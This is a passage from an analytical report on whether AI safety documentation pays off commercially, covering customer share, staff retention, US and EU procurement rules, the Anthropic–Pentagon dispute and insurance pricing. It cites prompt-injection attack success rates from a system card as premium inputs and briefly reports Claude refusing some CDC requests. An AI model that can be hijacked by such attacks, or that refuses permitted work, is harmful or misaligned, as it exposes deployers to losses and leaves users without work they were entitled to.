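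The opening pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) present safety mainly as an obligation. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. This balancing would be much less necessary if safety reliably increased profits. To help maintain the balance, a trust with no financial stake in the company will generally elect most of its directors.

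Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found that it played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In Mowshowitz's account, the core business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. None of Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways is about safety attracting customers.

Anthropic's accounts fluctuate too much to settle the question. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

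### Models that launched without a card

If buyers care about model cards, a developer's sales should suffer when it releases a model with a late or missing card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first model card about three weeks later. Stanford University (2025) calls the delay significant and notes that British lawmakers scrutinized it because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

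Business customers don't seem to have minded that Google's model card was late. Menlo estimated that Google's market share rose from 7% in 2023 to 20% by the middle of 2025, and credited strong adoption of the Gemini models, according to BigDATAwire. This rise is poor evidence that lateness was harmless, since Google might have grown faster with a card on time. In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and published a model card the same month. Its share fell from 21% to 9% over the following year, which is equally poor evidence that the prompt card drove customers away.

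Two other launches that spring are weak evidence that customers reward documentation. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, and open models' share of business usage fell from 19% to 11% in a year. Llama was the most popular open model, but Tully and colleagues attribute the drop to Llama falling behind the frontier, with no major release after April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI's market share fell from 34% in late 2024 to 25% by mid-2025, but it had already fallen to 34% from 50% a year earlier.

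Menlo's mid-2025 survey had only 150 respondents, so a 20% share has a margin of error of about six points. A three-week delay could have cost Google hundreds of millions of dollars in yearly sales without showing up in the survey. Menlo put the market at $8.4 billion a year, so two points would have been worth about $170 million and six points about $500 million.

### Customers and the Pentagon dispute

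Anthropic's dispute with the American military is a chance to see whether customers reward a public stance. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company wouldn't allow its models to be used for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also named the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still in court.

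Many customers seemed to approve, or at least not to mind. Claude soon reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. The Futurum Group reports that the number of Anthropic's business customers spending more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February to over 1,000 by early April. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in Ramp's data.

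The timing is suggestive, but Anthropic had also launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February. That month, AI agents overtook people as the main users of OpenRouter, a service through which developers use hundreds of different models. A customer spending $600,000 a year that doubled its use of agents would have crossed the $1 million line regardless of its opinion of the Pentagon. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI also proved less secure than it looked. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was recovering in Ramp's data by August.

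Anthropic has probably lost some customers because of the dispute too. Nolan quotes the company's warning to investors of "significant reputational harm", and says that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies that sell to the military have the most reason to hesitate. The total effect on sales could be positive or negative.

The dispute was about which uses Anthropic would allow, and a company could take the same position with a two-page model card, so customers were hardly rewarding the documentation. In the same month, Anthropic weakened its main safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 retreated from a pledge to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. The number of large customers doubled anyway. If businesses had cared much about the policy, one would expect some sign of it in those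 weeks, although the attention on the Pentagon could have hidden a small reaction.

### Keeping and attracting staff

A developer might also recover the cost of documentation if it helps keep researchers. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology careers, published the best-known comparison of retention in its *State of Talent* report in 2025. The table shows the percentage of each company's employees who were still there two years after joining. It also shows transparency scores from the year before and the year after, with Meta's taken from AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*.

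| Company | Still there after two years | Transparency score, 2024 | Transparency score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 51 | 46 |
| Google (DeepMind for staff) | 78% | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 64% | 60 | 31 |

The four companies rank in the same order on retention as on the December 2025 transparency scores, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The match is largely due to Meta's score halving after the 2024 edition. SignalFire published its retention figures seven months before the December 2025 scores existed, so the 2024 scores are closer to what employees could have known. In that edition, Meta was the most transparent of the four, yet it had the worst retention.

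SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely in the case of DeepMind. These ratios may partly reflect that Anthropic was smaller and hiring quickly. If the figures don't adjust for the number of staff, a company with three times as many engineers as its rival would lose three times as many to it, even if engineers at both were equally likely to switch. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to autonomy for researchers, open debate and flexible working.

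Pay doesn't fully explain where researchers choose to work. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some researchers packages reportedly worth $100 million or more, and Amodei said that many people at Anthropic had turned Meta down. Their Anthropic shares also gave them a financial reason to stay. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's stock has risen so much that revaluing the notes it had sold to investors produced an $80 billion accounting loss.

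People who resign over safety often say why, and they usually describe what a company does or lets them say:

- **Jan Leike**, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024 and soon joined Anthropic. Leike said that safety had taken second place to products and that the team had struggled to get computing power.
- **Daniel Kokotajlo** left OpenAI the same spring, having lost confidence that it would act responsibly with very advanced AI. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of the family's wealth as a result. (OpenAI later said it would not take the shares.)
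- **Miles Brundage**, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024, partly for more freedom to publish.
- **Mrinank Sharma**, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions there.

Kokotajlo's case shows that some researchers will give up a great deal of money over safety. None of the four left because a system card lacked detail, although Brundage's wish to publish is at least related. A company that lets its researchers publish uncomfortable findings will probably have more to put in its system cards, so freedom to publish and detailed system cards could come from the same culture.

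Current employees also have little need for published documents, because they can see how the company behaves. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta's whistleblower policy is reasonable as written, but that Meta undermines it by enforcing an agreement not to criticize the company. Staff will know this whatever the policy says. Job applicants know much less, so any effect of documentation should be stronger on hiring than on retention, and SignalFire's retention figures would show little of it.

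The best evidence that a document mattered to staff comes from *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, which reports that Anthropic employees told a longtime critic, on more than a dozen occasions, that the Responsible Scaling Policy "binds them to a mast". The phrase alludes to Ulysses, and they meant that the commitment would hold when the company was tempted to break it. These accounts are secondhand and come from people who had already joined, but they suggest that the policy reassured some of them. They valued it because it restrained the company, so a longer version with a weaker commitment would presumably have reassured them less.

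Anthropic was attracting safety researchers well before it published the policy in September 2023, so its early appeal must have come from its mission and founders. The founders had left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and said they would put safety first, and many people in the field encouraged engineers to apply to Anthropic.

Surveys suggest that machine learning researchers care about safety in general. Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 of them in 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and 68% said the field should give safety a higher priority. These answers don't show whether safety would affect their choice between job offers with different salaries.

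Even a small effect on retention could be valuable, because AI researchers are expensive to replace. Suppose a company hires 1,000 people and replacing each one who leaves costs $500,000. Keeping 80% of them for two years instead of 67% would save $65 million. A single system card, at about $6 million, would pay for itself if it accounted for about a tenth of that difference. Six such cards published in those two years would have to account for more than half of it, which seems very unlikely given the reasons people state for leaving.

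### Why so few companies can't settle it

Sales could depend on documentation, but also on model quality, coding performance, price, cloud partnerships, brand, sales force size, data security and the company's public stance. With nine companies and nine possible causes, a statistician can nearly always find weights that reproduce every company's sales exactly, even if none of the causes is real, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

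Even if documentation were the only cause under study, a correlation across nine companies would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. Reliably detecting a more plausible correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 companies, and there aren't 85 frontier developers. Success can also lead to better documentation, as it may for popular models on Hugging Face.

A natural experiment, in which the documents change but the product stays the same, would help. Model cards published after launch provide one, if researchers study the day the card appears instead of the day the model launches. Gemini 2.5 Pro was on sale for about three weeks before its card came out. Google could compare daily use just before and just after publication, using rival models to account for general trends. OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models, could do the same for every one whose card came late.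 A one-off jump of 2% would be hard to detect for one model, but might be visible across several dozen.

Translations would allow a cleaner test. A developer could publish a system card in English at launch and release the German, Japanese and Korean versions on randomly chosen dates over the next few months. If sales in each country rose after the translation for that country appeared, the model's quality couldn't be the reason. Many buyers in those countries read English, though, so the test would probably underestimate the documentation's effect on sales.

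If a law required detailed cards only from developers above a certain revenue, researchers could compare companies just above and just below that threshold. However, hardly any frontier developers would be close enough to it.

Experiments on hiring would be easier. A recruiter could send every candidate the same message about a job, adding a link to the company's safety framework for a random half. If 20% normally replied, about 1,000 candidates in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 25%. The company could then track who in each group accepted an offer and at what salary. Comparing job offers that differ in pay, computing power, freedom to publish and the strength of the safety framework could show how much salary researchers would give up for each of the other three.

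## Government contracts: the rules and the awards

Governments are easier to study than most customers because they publish their purchasing rules and sometimes have to defend their decisions in court. Since December 2025, US federal agencies have had to ask for a model card or something similar when they buy a language model. The rule rewards vendors for having a card, but much less for writing a good one. The Pentagon's best-known AI contracts set the same spending limit for developers with very different records on documentation.

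### What American agencies must ask for

The rule is memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which Russell Vought directs. The memo tells agencies how to carry out a presidential order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. The order requires language models that agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and to avoid favoring an ideology. Agencies collect documents mainly to check those two things, not to find out how a model handles jailbreaks or dangerous requests.

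Agencies must request four items from every vendor:

| Item | What it is | What would probably satisfy the request |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | The developer's rules on what customers may do with the model | The standard policy |
| Model, system or data card | A summary that often covers training, risks, safeguards and benchmark scores | One card of any of the three types |
| User resources | Tutorials, developer guides and similar help | Existing product manuals |
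| Feedback channel | A way for users to report outputs that break the two principles | A general email inbox |

The memo explicitly accepts the inbox. The other entries in the last column are an interpretation, based on the memo setting no minimum length for a card and listing no tests that a card must report.

An agency can ask for more if it thinks it needs to. For example, it can request the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers, the methods and results of bias tests, or a list of what the content filters block. It can also ask about training done abroad and changes made by a reseller or to comply with foreign regulations. But Vought says such requests should focus on actions directly relevant to the two principles. The list includes testing by simulated attackers only as a way of finding bias. An agency worried about prompt injection would do better to rely on the budget office's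 earlier memos about buying and using AI, which remain in force.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It doesn't cover national security systems, but it encourages agencies to follow its rules for those systems where practicable. It also exempts models that agencies get under free open-source licenses and AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork.

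Most frontier developers can meet these demands with documents they already have. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's advice to contractors, notes that the memo bans no particular model and that many developers already publish at least some of the information. The memo may therefore do more to make developers without a card write one than to help the developers with the best cards.

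### Pass or fail

As written, M-26-04 sets an entry requirement that agencies can choose to make a graded reward. Vought tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment. If a vendor violates them and refuses to fix the violation, the agency can end the contract.

A footnote says the disclosures "may also be used more broadly in the evaluation of offers" if the agency lists suitable criteria when it invites bids. Whether a better card then helps a vendor depends on how the federal agency chooses between offers. If the agency weighs quality against price and says that documentation counts, its staff can prefer the vendor with the better card, even at a higher price. If it takes the cheapest acceptable offer, a better card gives no advantage once the vendor has met the requirements.

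The memo also gives vendors a reason to say less. Crowell & Moring warns that a vendor that fails to meet a material requirement could lose the contract, be suspended from government work or be held liable under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that cheat the government. A longer card contains more statements that could turn out to be wrong, so a cautious lawyer might well advise a vendor to submit the shortest document that meets the requirements.

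It's hard to tell from outside how agencies have used the memo, because it doesn't require them to publish the cards they receive or report whether a card changed a decision. Some of the best-documented civilian decisions about AI suppliers from early 2026 are decisions to stop using Claude, which Judge Rita Lin describes in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). President Trump told every agency to drop Anthropic on February 27. The same day, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies, announced that it was suspending Claude on its shared AI service. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model. State Department staff wrote that they were canceling "per POTUS".

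None of the agency messages that Lin quotes mentions a model card. The episode is a poor test of M-26-04, since the agencies were obeying a presidential order and their new policies weren't due for another two weeks. But it shows that a vendor with some of the longest model cards in the industry could lose most of its federal business in a week for reasons other than its documentation.

Prices were also too low to include much of a reward for documentation. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with GSA to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. xAI later offered Grok to agencies for 42 cents. The developers presumably hoped to charge more later, so any benefit from better documentation would have to appear in those later sales.

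### Europe's model clauses

The European Union's equivalent is much more demanding, but voluntary. A group of public buyers and procurement specialists, with support from the European Commission, wrote model clauses that public bodies can attach to contracts for AI systems. The current version, from March 2025, has a full set of clauses for systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits, and a lighter set for other systems.

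Under the full set, the supplier has to manage risks throughout the system's life, document how the system works, keep records of its operation and design it so that people can oversee it. The supplier also has to give the buyer instructions for use and help explain how the system reached a decision. The buyer can audit the supplier to check all this.

| | M-26-04 | EU model clauses (high-risk set) |
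|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes, for federal agencies outside national security | Only if the buyer puts the clauses in the contract |
| Main concern | Truthfulness and political neutrality | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Documents | Four basic items, with more on request | Technical documentation, instructions, records and explanations |
| Can the buyer check them? | The agency can ask for more information | The buyer can audit the supplier |
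| Who benefits from more detail? | Possibly a bidder, if the agency scores it | Mainly the buyer, after the contract is signed |

The audit right lets buyers check all this themselves. But the clauses set out what the winner must do, and they are the same for every bidder, so they raise the minimum standard without rewarding a supplier that exceeds it.

Documentation could earn a graded reward if it were one of the criteria for choosing a winner. European public bodies usually have to publish the weight they give each criterion. In an invented example, a city gives 60 points for performance, 30 for price and 10 for documentation. The cheapest bid gets all 30 points for price, and one that costs 25% more gets 24. If the more expensive vendor scores 9 for documentation and the cheaper one scores 3, the better documents make up for the whole difference in price. A real tender with such a criterion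 would let a researcher calculate what a good system card is worth.

### Four developers, one ceiling

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts come closest to a direct comparison of frontier developers by one government buyer. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received an agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's became public in June, and the Pentagon announced the other three on July 14. Anthropic's was a two-year agreement to help bring AI into use across the department.

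The four companies differed greatly in their documentation. Anthropic had published a system card of about 120 pages for its Claude 4 models that May. xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card five days before the July announcement. It published a model card on August 20, about five weeks after the award.

The missing card didn't stop xAI from getting the contract or lower the contract's ceiling. M-26-04 did not exist yet, but it probably wouldn't have changed much. Under it, the missing card might have delayed xAI by five weeks, and the card xAI eventually published would have satisfied the request.

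Equal ceilings are weaker evidence that the Pentagon ignored quality altogether. A ceiling is the most the department can spend, so it could have ordered much more from one developer than another. The developers may also have given it private documents. Comparing actual orders would be more informative, but it would still not separate the effect of the documents from that of model quality.

If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million with Anthropic over two years, the $100 million a year would be about 0.15% of the company's annualized sales in the third quarter of 2026. One year's spending would cover the $65 million cost of a one-week delay in the mildest case considered earlier, but only if the contract depended on the document that caused the delay.

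### Grok and classified systems

In February 2026 the Pentagon went further and signed an agreement to let Grok into classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Secretary of War Pete Hegseth about it the following month. According to her office's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026), the department had reportedly ignored concerns from several agencies, including GSA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's classified review reportedly found security problems with Grok that other models didn't have.

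Warren also cited reports that the Pentagon's head of responsible AI had resigned after circulating memos about Grok's safety and getting little response. Grok had reportedly given users advice on committing murder and leaked private conversations, and Warren feared that it might also leak military plans.

Warren's office also says it was unclear what assurances or documentation xAI had provided about Grok's safeguards and data handling, and whether the Pentagon had evaluated them before granting access. Warren asked for the agreement, the Pentagon's communications with xAI and an account of the safeguards by March 30.

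This evidence is mostly secondhand and comes from a political opponent of the administration. The Pentagon may also have had a thorough file on Grok that it couldn't share. Still, if the reports are right, officials went ahead despite specific warnings about this model from the government's own experts. A buyer that discounts a classified NSA review is unlikely to be swayed by a longer model card.

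Grok's access grew further on August 31, when the Pentagon announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its AI portal for staff (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was not included, although Anthropic had been negotiating to join the portal a year earlier.

### How Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed some offensive hacking and intelligence work, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court found that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

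The dispute began in the fall of 2025, during the talks about GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude to be used "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military business, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without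 restrictions.

Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. Trump issued his order to the agencies the next day. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Formal notice arrived on March 4. That morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

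The Pentagon's main argument was that a supplier shouldn't have a say in military operations. Michael said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the military called to ask, which would have been a bad arrangement during a battle. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable its software at a critical moment or alter a future version to suit its own views.

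Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from "how these particular models behave", including how they fail. Anthropic also said it had no way to change or shut down a deployed model. It told the Pentagon that it had no objection to the operation and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

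The dispute was about permitted uses, and neither side complained about Anthropic's system cards. The closest link to documentation is the acceptable use policy, one of the four items M-26-04 tells agencies to request, but that policy restricts customers rather than informing them as a system card does.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had applied the label under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

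| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court, California | Temporarily blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the first label |
| April 8 | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Leaves the second label in force while it considers the case |
| August 27 | District court, California | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims and sets aside the first label |
| September 25 | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upholds the second label by two votes to one |

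In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the second label, weighing national security against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In its August ruling, the district court found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, violating its right to free speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The first law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic fit that description. Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warning, because a few days before calling the company a danger they had threatened to force it to supply Claude, and they kept negotiating with it afterward.

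Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another AI vendor by lawful means, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology.

A month later the appeals court reached the opposite result under the second law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended. The majority held that good intentions were irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic's lack of a kill switch didn't settle the matter either, because the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

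Because the definitions differ, both courts could be right about the labels. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about motive. Lin found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, while the appeals court found that it was responding to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the 2018 law was not meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and risking the same label.

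The Pentagon didn't wait for the ruling before moving its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on September 11 that the move was nearly finished. Even if Anthropic wins, it would have to persuade the department to move back.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed smaller panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since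 2018.

### What a reputation for safety was worth to the Pentagon

Anthropic's reputation for safety seems to have helped it little with the Pentagon once the dispute began, and its public stance hurt it considerably. Michael's memo warned that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Safety documentation is meant to reduce this kind of worry, and few developers had published more of it than Anthropic. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's black box. The district court found that by then the only factor unique to Anthropic was "trust", and the government's reasons for distrusting the company were mostly about its public statements.

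The Pentagon may also need a developer's documents less than most buyers do. It and its cloud providers run their own tests on each new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests. A small company deciding whether to let an agent read its email can't run such tests, so it might value published documents even though the Pentagon is indifferent to them.

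The case also shows that candor can be commercially risky. Amodei used evidence about Claude's failures to argue that the military shouldn't use it for certain tasks. Telling customers where a model is unreliable is one of the main purposes of safety documentation, but a customer that has already decided to use AI for those tasks may prefer a vendor that says nothing. Anthropic lost the contract mainly because it refused those uses. It would probably have kept the contract if it had described the same weaknesses and left the decision to the Pentagon.

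Officials were much more consistent in wanting capable models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, while the second label was in force. Within weeks, Amodei was discussing it with the White House, and news reports said the NSA and NASA had begun using it. Anthropic had briefed officials on the model beforehand and spent its own money helping to secure important software, which may have earned some goodwill. But the government most likely returned to Anthropic because Mythos was exceptionally good at finding security flaws.

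Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's $200 million ceiling. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the label. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic had an interest in making the harm look serious, and its later growth shows that the worst losses didn't happen. The March injunction had blocked the widest measures before they could take full effect.

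Anthropic still treats its position on safety as a political risk, warning in its share prospectus that it could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A different administration might value a reputation for safety, so a developer can't easily predict whether that reputation will help or hurt during a large government contract, which can last several years.

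### Documents that do open doors

The American government does reward more extensive documentation of data security. Under its FedRAMP program, a company that wants to sell online services to agencies documents its security controls, and an independent assessor usually tests them. The program has traditionally had three main levels, from roughly 150 controls at the lowest to roughly 400 at the highest. Agencies can use a service at the highest level for much more sensitive data.

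Vendors that document and prove more can sell to more of the government, with access increasing in large steps. According to the district court, Claude received authorization at the highest FedRAMP level in June 2025, along with approval for sensitive but unclassified military work. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. Without such approvals, agencies generally couldn't have used Claude for that work, regardless of what its system card contained.

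Even in government contracting, the documents determined what Anthropic was eligible to sell, but it's less clear that they won it an award. The $200 million agreement came a month after the FedRAMP authorization, but xAI got an agreement with the same ceiling. Like a SOC 2 report, the authorization covers little about how the model behaves. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was refusing some of its requests because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version instead of the one built for government. Unlike a security certificate, a plain description of each version's safeguards might have prevented the problem.

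An approval also does not guarantee that an agency will keep buying. In March 2026, nine months after Claude received its authorization, the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

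## Insurers: exclusions, certificates and prices

Insurers have a more direct reason than most government buyers to care how often a model fails, because they pay for some of the failures. If documentation showed them which customers were safer, they could charge those customers less and still make a profit. But so far, many large insurers are securing the right to exclude AI losses from their policies, and the few that assess AI systems rely mostly on their own tests and questions. Even a generous discount would save a frontier developer only a few million dollars a year on the cover it can currently buy.

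### From a test result to a premium

To set a price, an insurer has to predict how often losses will occur, how large they will be and how many customers will suffer them at the same time. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a formula for AI agents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and the 36 co-authors include people from large insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. In simplified form, the formula is

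premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is how much the customer uses the AI. The adjustments reflect the system's design and safeguards, the customer's industry, and the risk that many customers will claim at once.

An insurer could use the prompt injection results in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 to help set a premium. Suppose a company's coding agent will face ten serious attacks a year, one successful attack in 20 leads to a claim, and the average claim is $500,000. The insurer adds 50% for the risk of simultaneous claims and wants a 20% margin.

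| Attack success rate in the card | Expected claims per year | Expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.26% (older attacker, no extra filter) | 0.05 | $23,000 | $43,000 |
| 56.87% (stronger attacker, no extra filter) | 0.28 | $142,000 | $267,000 |
| 12.80% (stronger attacker, extra filter) | 0.06 | $32,000 | $60,000 |

With the detail in the card, an insurer could work out how much the filter was worth and charge a customer $207,000 less for turning it on. Knowing only that attacks sometimes succeed wouldn't be enough to set that discount. The customer would get the saving, however, and Anthropic would benefit only if cheaper insurance drew customers to its model.

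Only the success rates in the example come from the card, and the other inputs are invented. The highest premium is six times the lowest, depending on which success rate the insurer uses. A real insurer would estimate the other inputs from past claims, but there are few claims and the amounts vary enormously. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

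In *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* (Insurance Thought Leadership), the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve says that underwriters need a validated chain linking an observable signal to how often losses occur, how large they are and how they affect a whole portfolio. Proeve hasn't seen anyone demonstrate that chain publicly. Some weather insurance works because both sides agree in advance to accept a weather station's reading. A hallucination rate is much less stable, since it changes with the test questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business using the model.

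The effect across a portfolio may be the hardest part to estimate. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, totaling $10 million, and will see more than 20 claims less than once every 500 years. If all the customers use the same model and a single defect would hit them all, the average yearly loss is still $10 million, but it comes as a $1 billion loss about once a century. The insurer would need far more capital to survive that loss, and would charge customers for it.

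Three developers supply more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one model's failure could realistically affect many of an insurer's customers at once. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* cites estimates that an outage at one large technology provider in November 2025 cost between $5 billion and $15 billion. A system card describes how one model fails, but an insurer also needs to know how many of its customers depend on that model. Good documentation could make this problem slightly worse if it persuaded more customers to choose the same developer.

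### Gallagher Re's objection

Gallagher Re, a broker that helps insurers buy their own insurance, published a report on AI testing in June 2026. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) summarizes the report's main finding that developers and researchers did not design current evaluations for underwriting. Benchmarks measure performance on fixed tasks in controlled conditions, but insurers want to know how a model fails, how often, and whether the same failure would affect many customers. Developers also optimize their models for popular benchmarks, which can raise scores without making the models more reliable.

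This criticism applies more to xAI's Grok 4.6 card, which focuses on capabilities, than to Anthropic's tests with Shade. Gallagher Re recommends more adversarial testing of that kind. But an attack success rate in 40 prepared scenarios doesn't measure the rate of losses among paying customers.

Gallagher Re's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from general release. The model had a long system card, and the UK's AI Security Institute had published tests of it, but Gallagher Re still thought that insurers needed wider independent access. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, told Mixides. By that standard, more documentation from Anthropic would have made little difference.

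Pocock also warned that without better evaluations, insurers might treat "scale and brand as proxies for safety". Google and OpenAI would then get better terms for being large and well known, whatever their system cards contained.

### Insuring the developer or the deployer

The largest reported policy covering an AI developer against claims is OpenAI's. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 study from CSIS, a Washington policy institute, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged the policy, said the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity to cover the companies that make frontier models.

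Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. The writers in that case objected to how the company had used their work in training, so jailbreak test results would not have helped an insurer foresee the claim. A full account of the training data might have, but developers publish much less about their training data than about jailbreak tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can't offer much of a reward for documentation, because any discount it gives the parent reduces its own income. The group saves money only if the captive passes some of the risk to outside insurers and they charge less because of the documentation.

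Deployers need insurance partly because developers accept little liability. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, although OpenAI and several other developers do protect customers against intellectual property claims. If an airline pays $200,000 a year for a model and the model causes $5 million of losses, the airline can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. The airline's insurer therefore has good reason to ask how the model behaves.

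Much of the risk depends on the airline, though, and OpenAI can't cover that part in a system card. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask whether an agent deals with customers, whether it takes actions or only recommends them, and how closely people supervise it. They think some of the most useful information is about the staff in charge, including whether those staff can explain the agent's safeguards.

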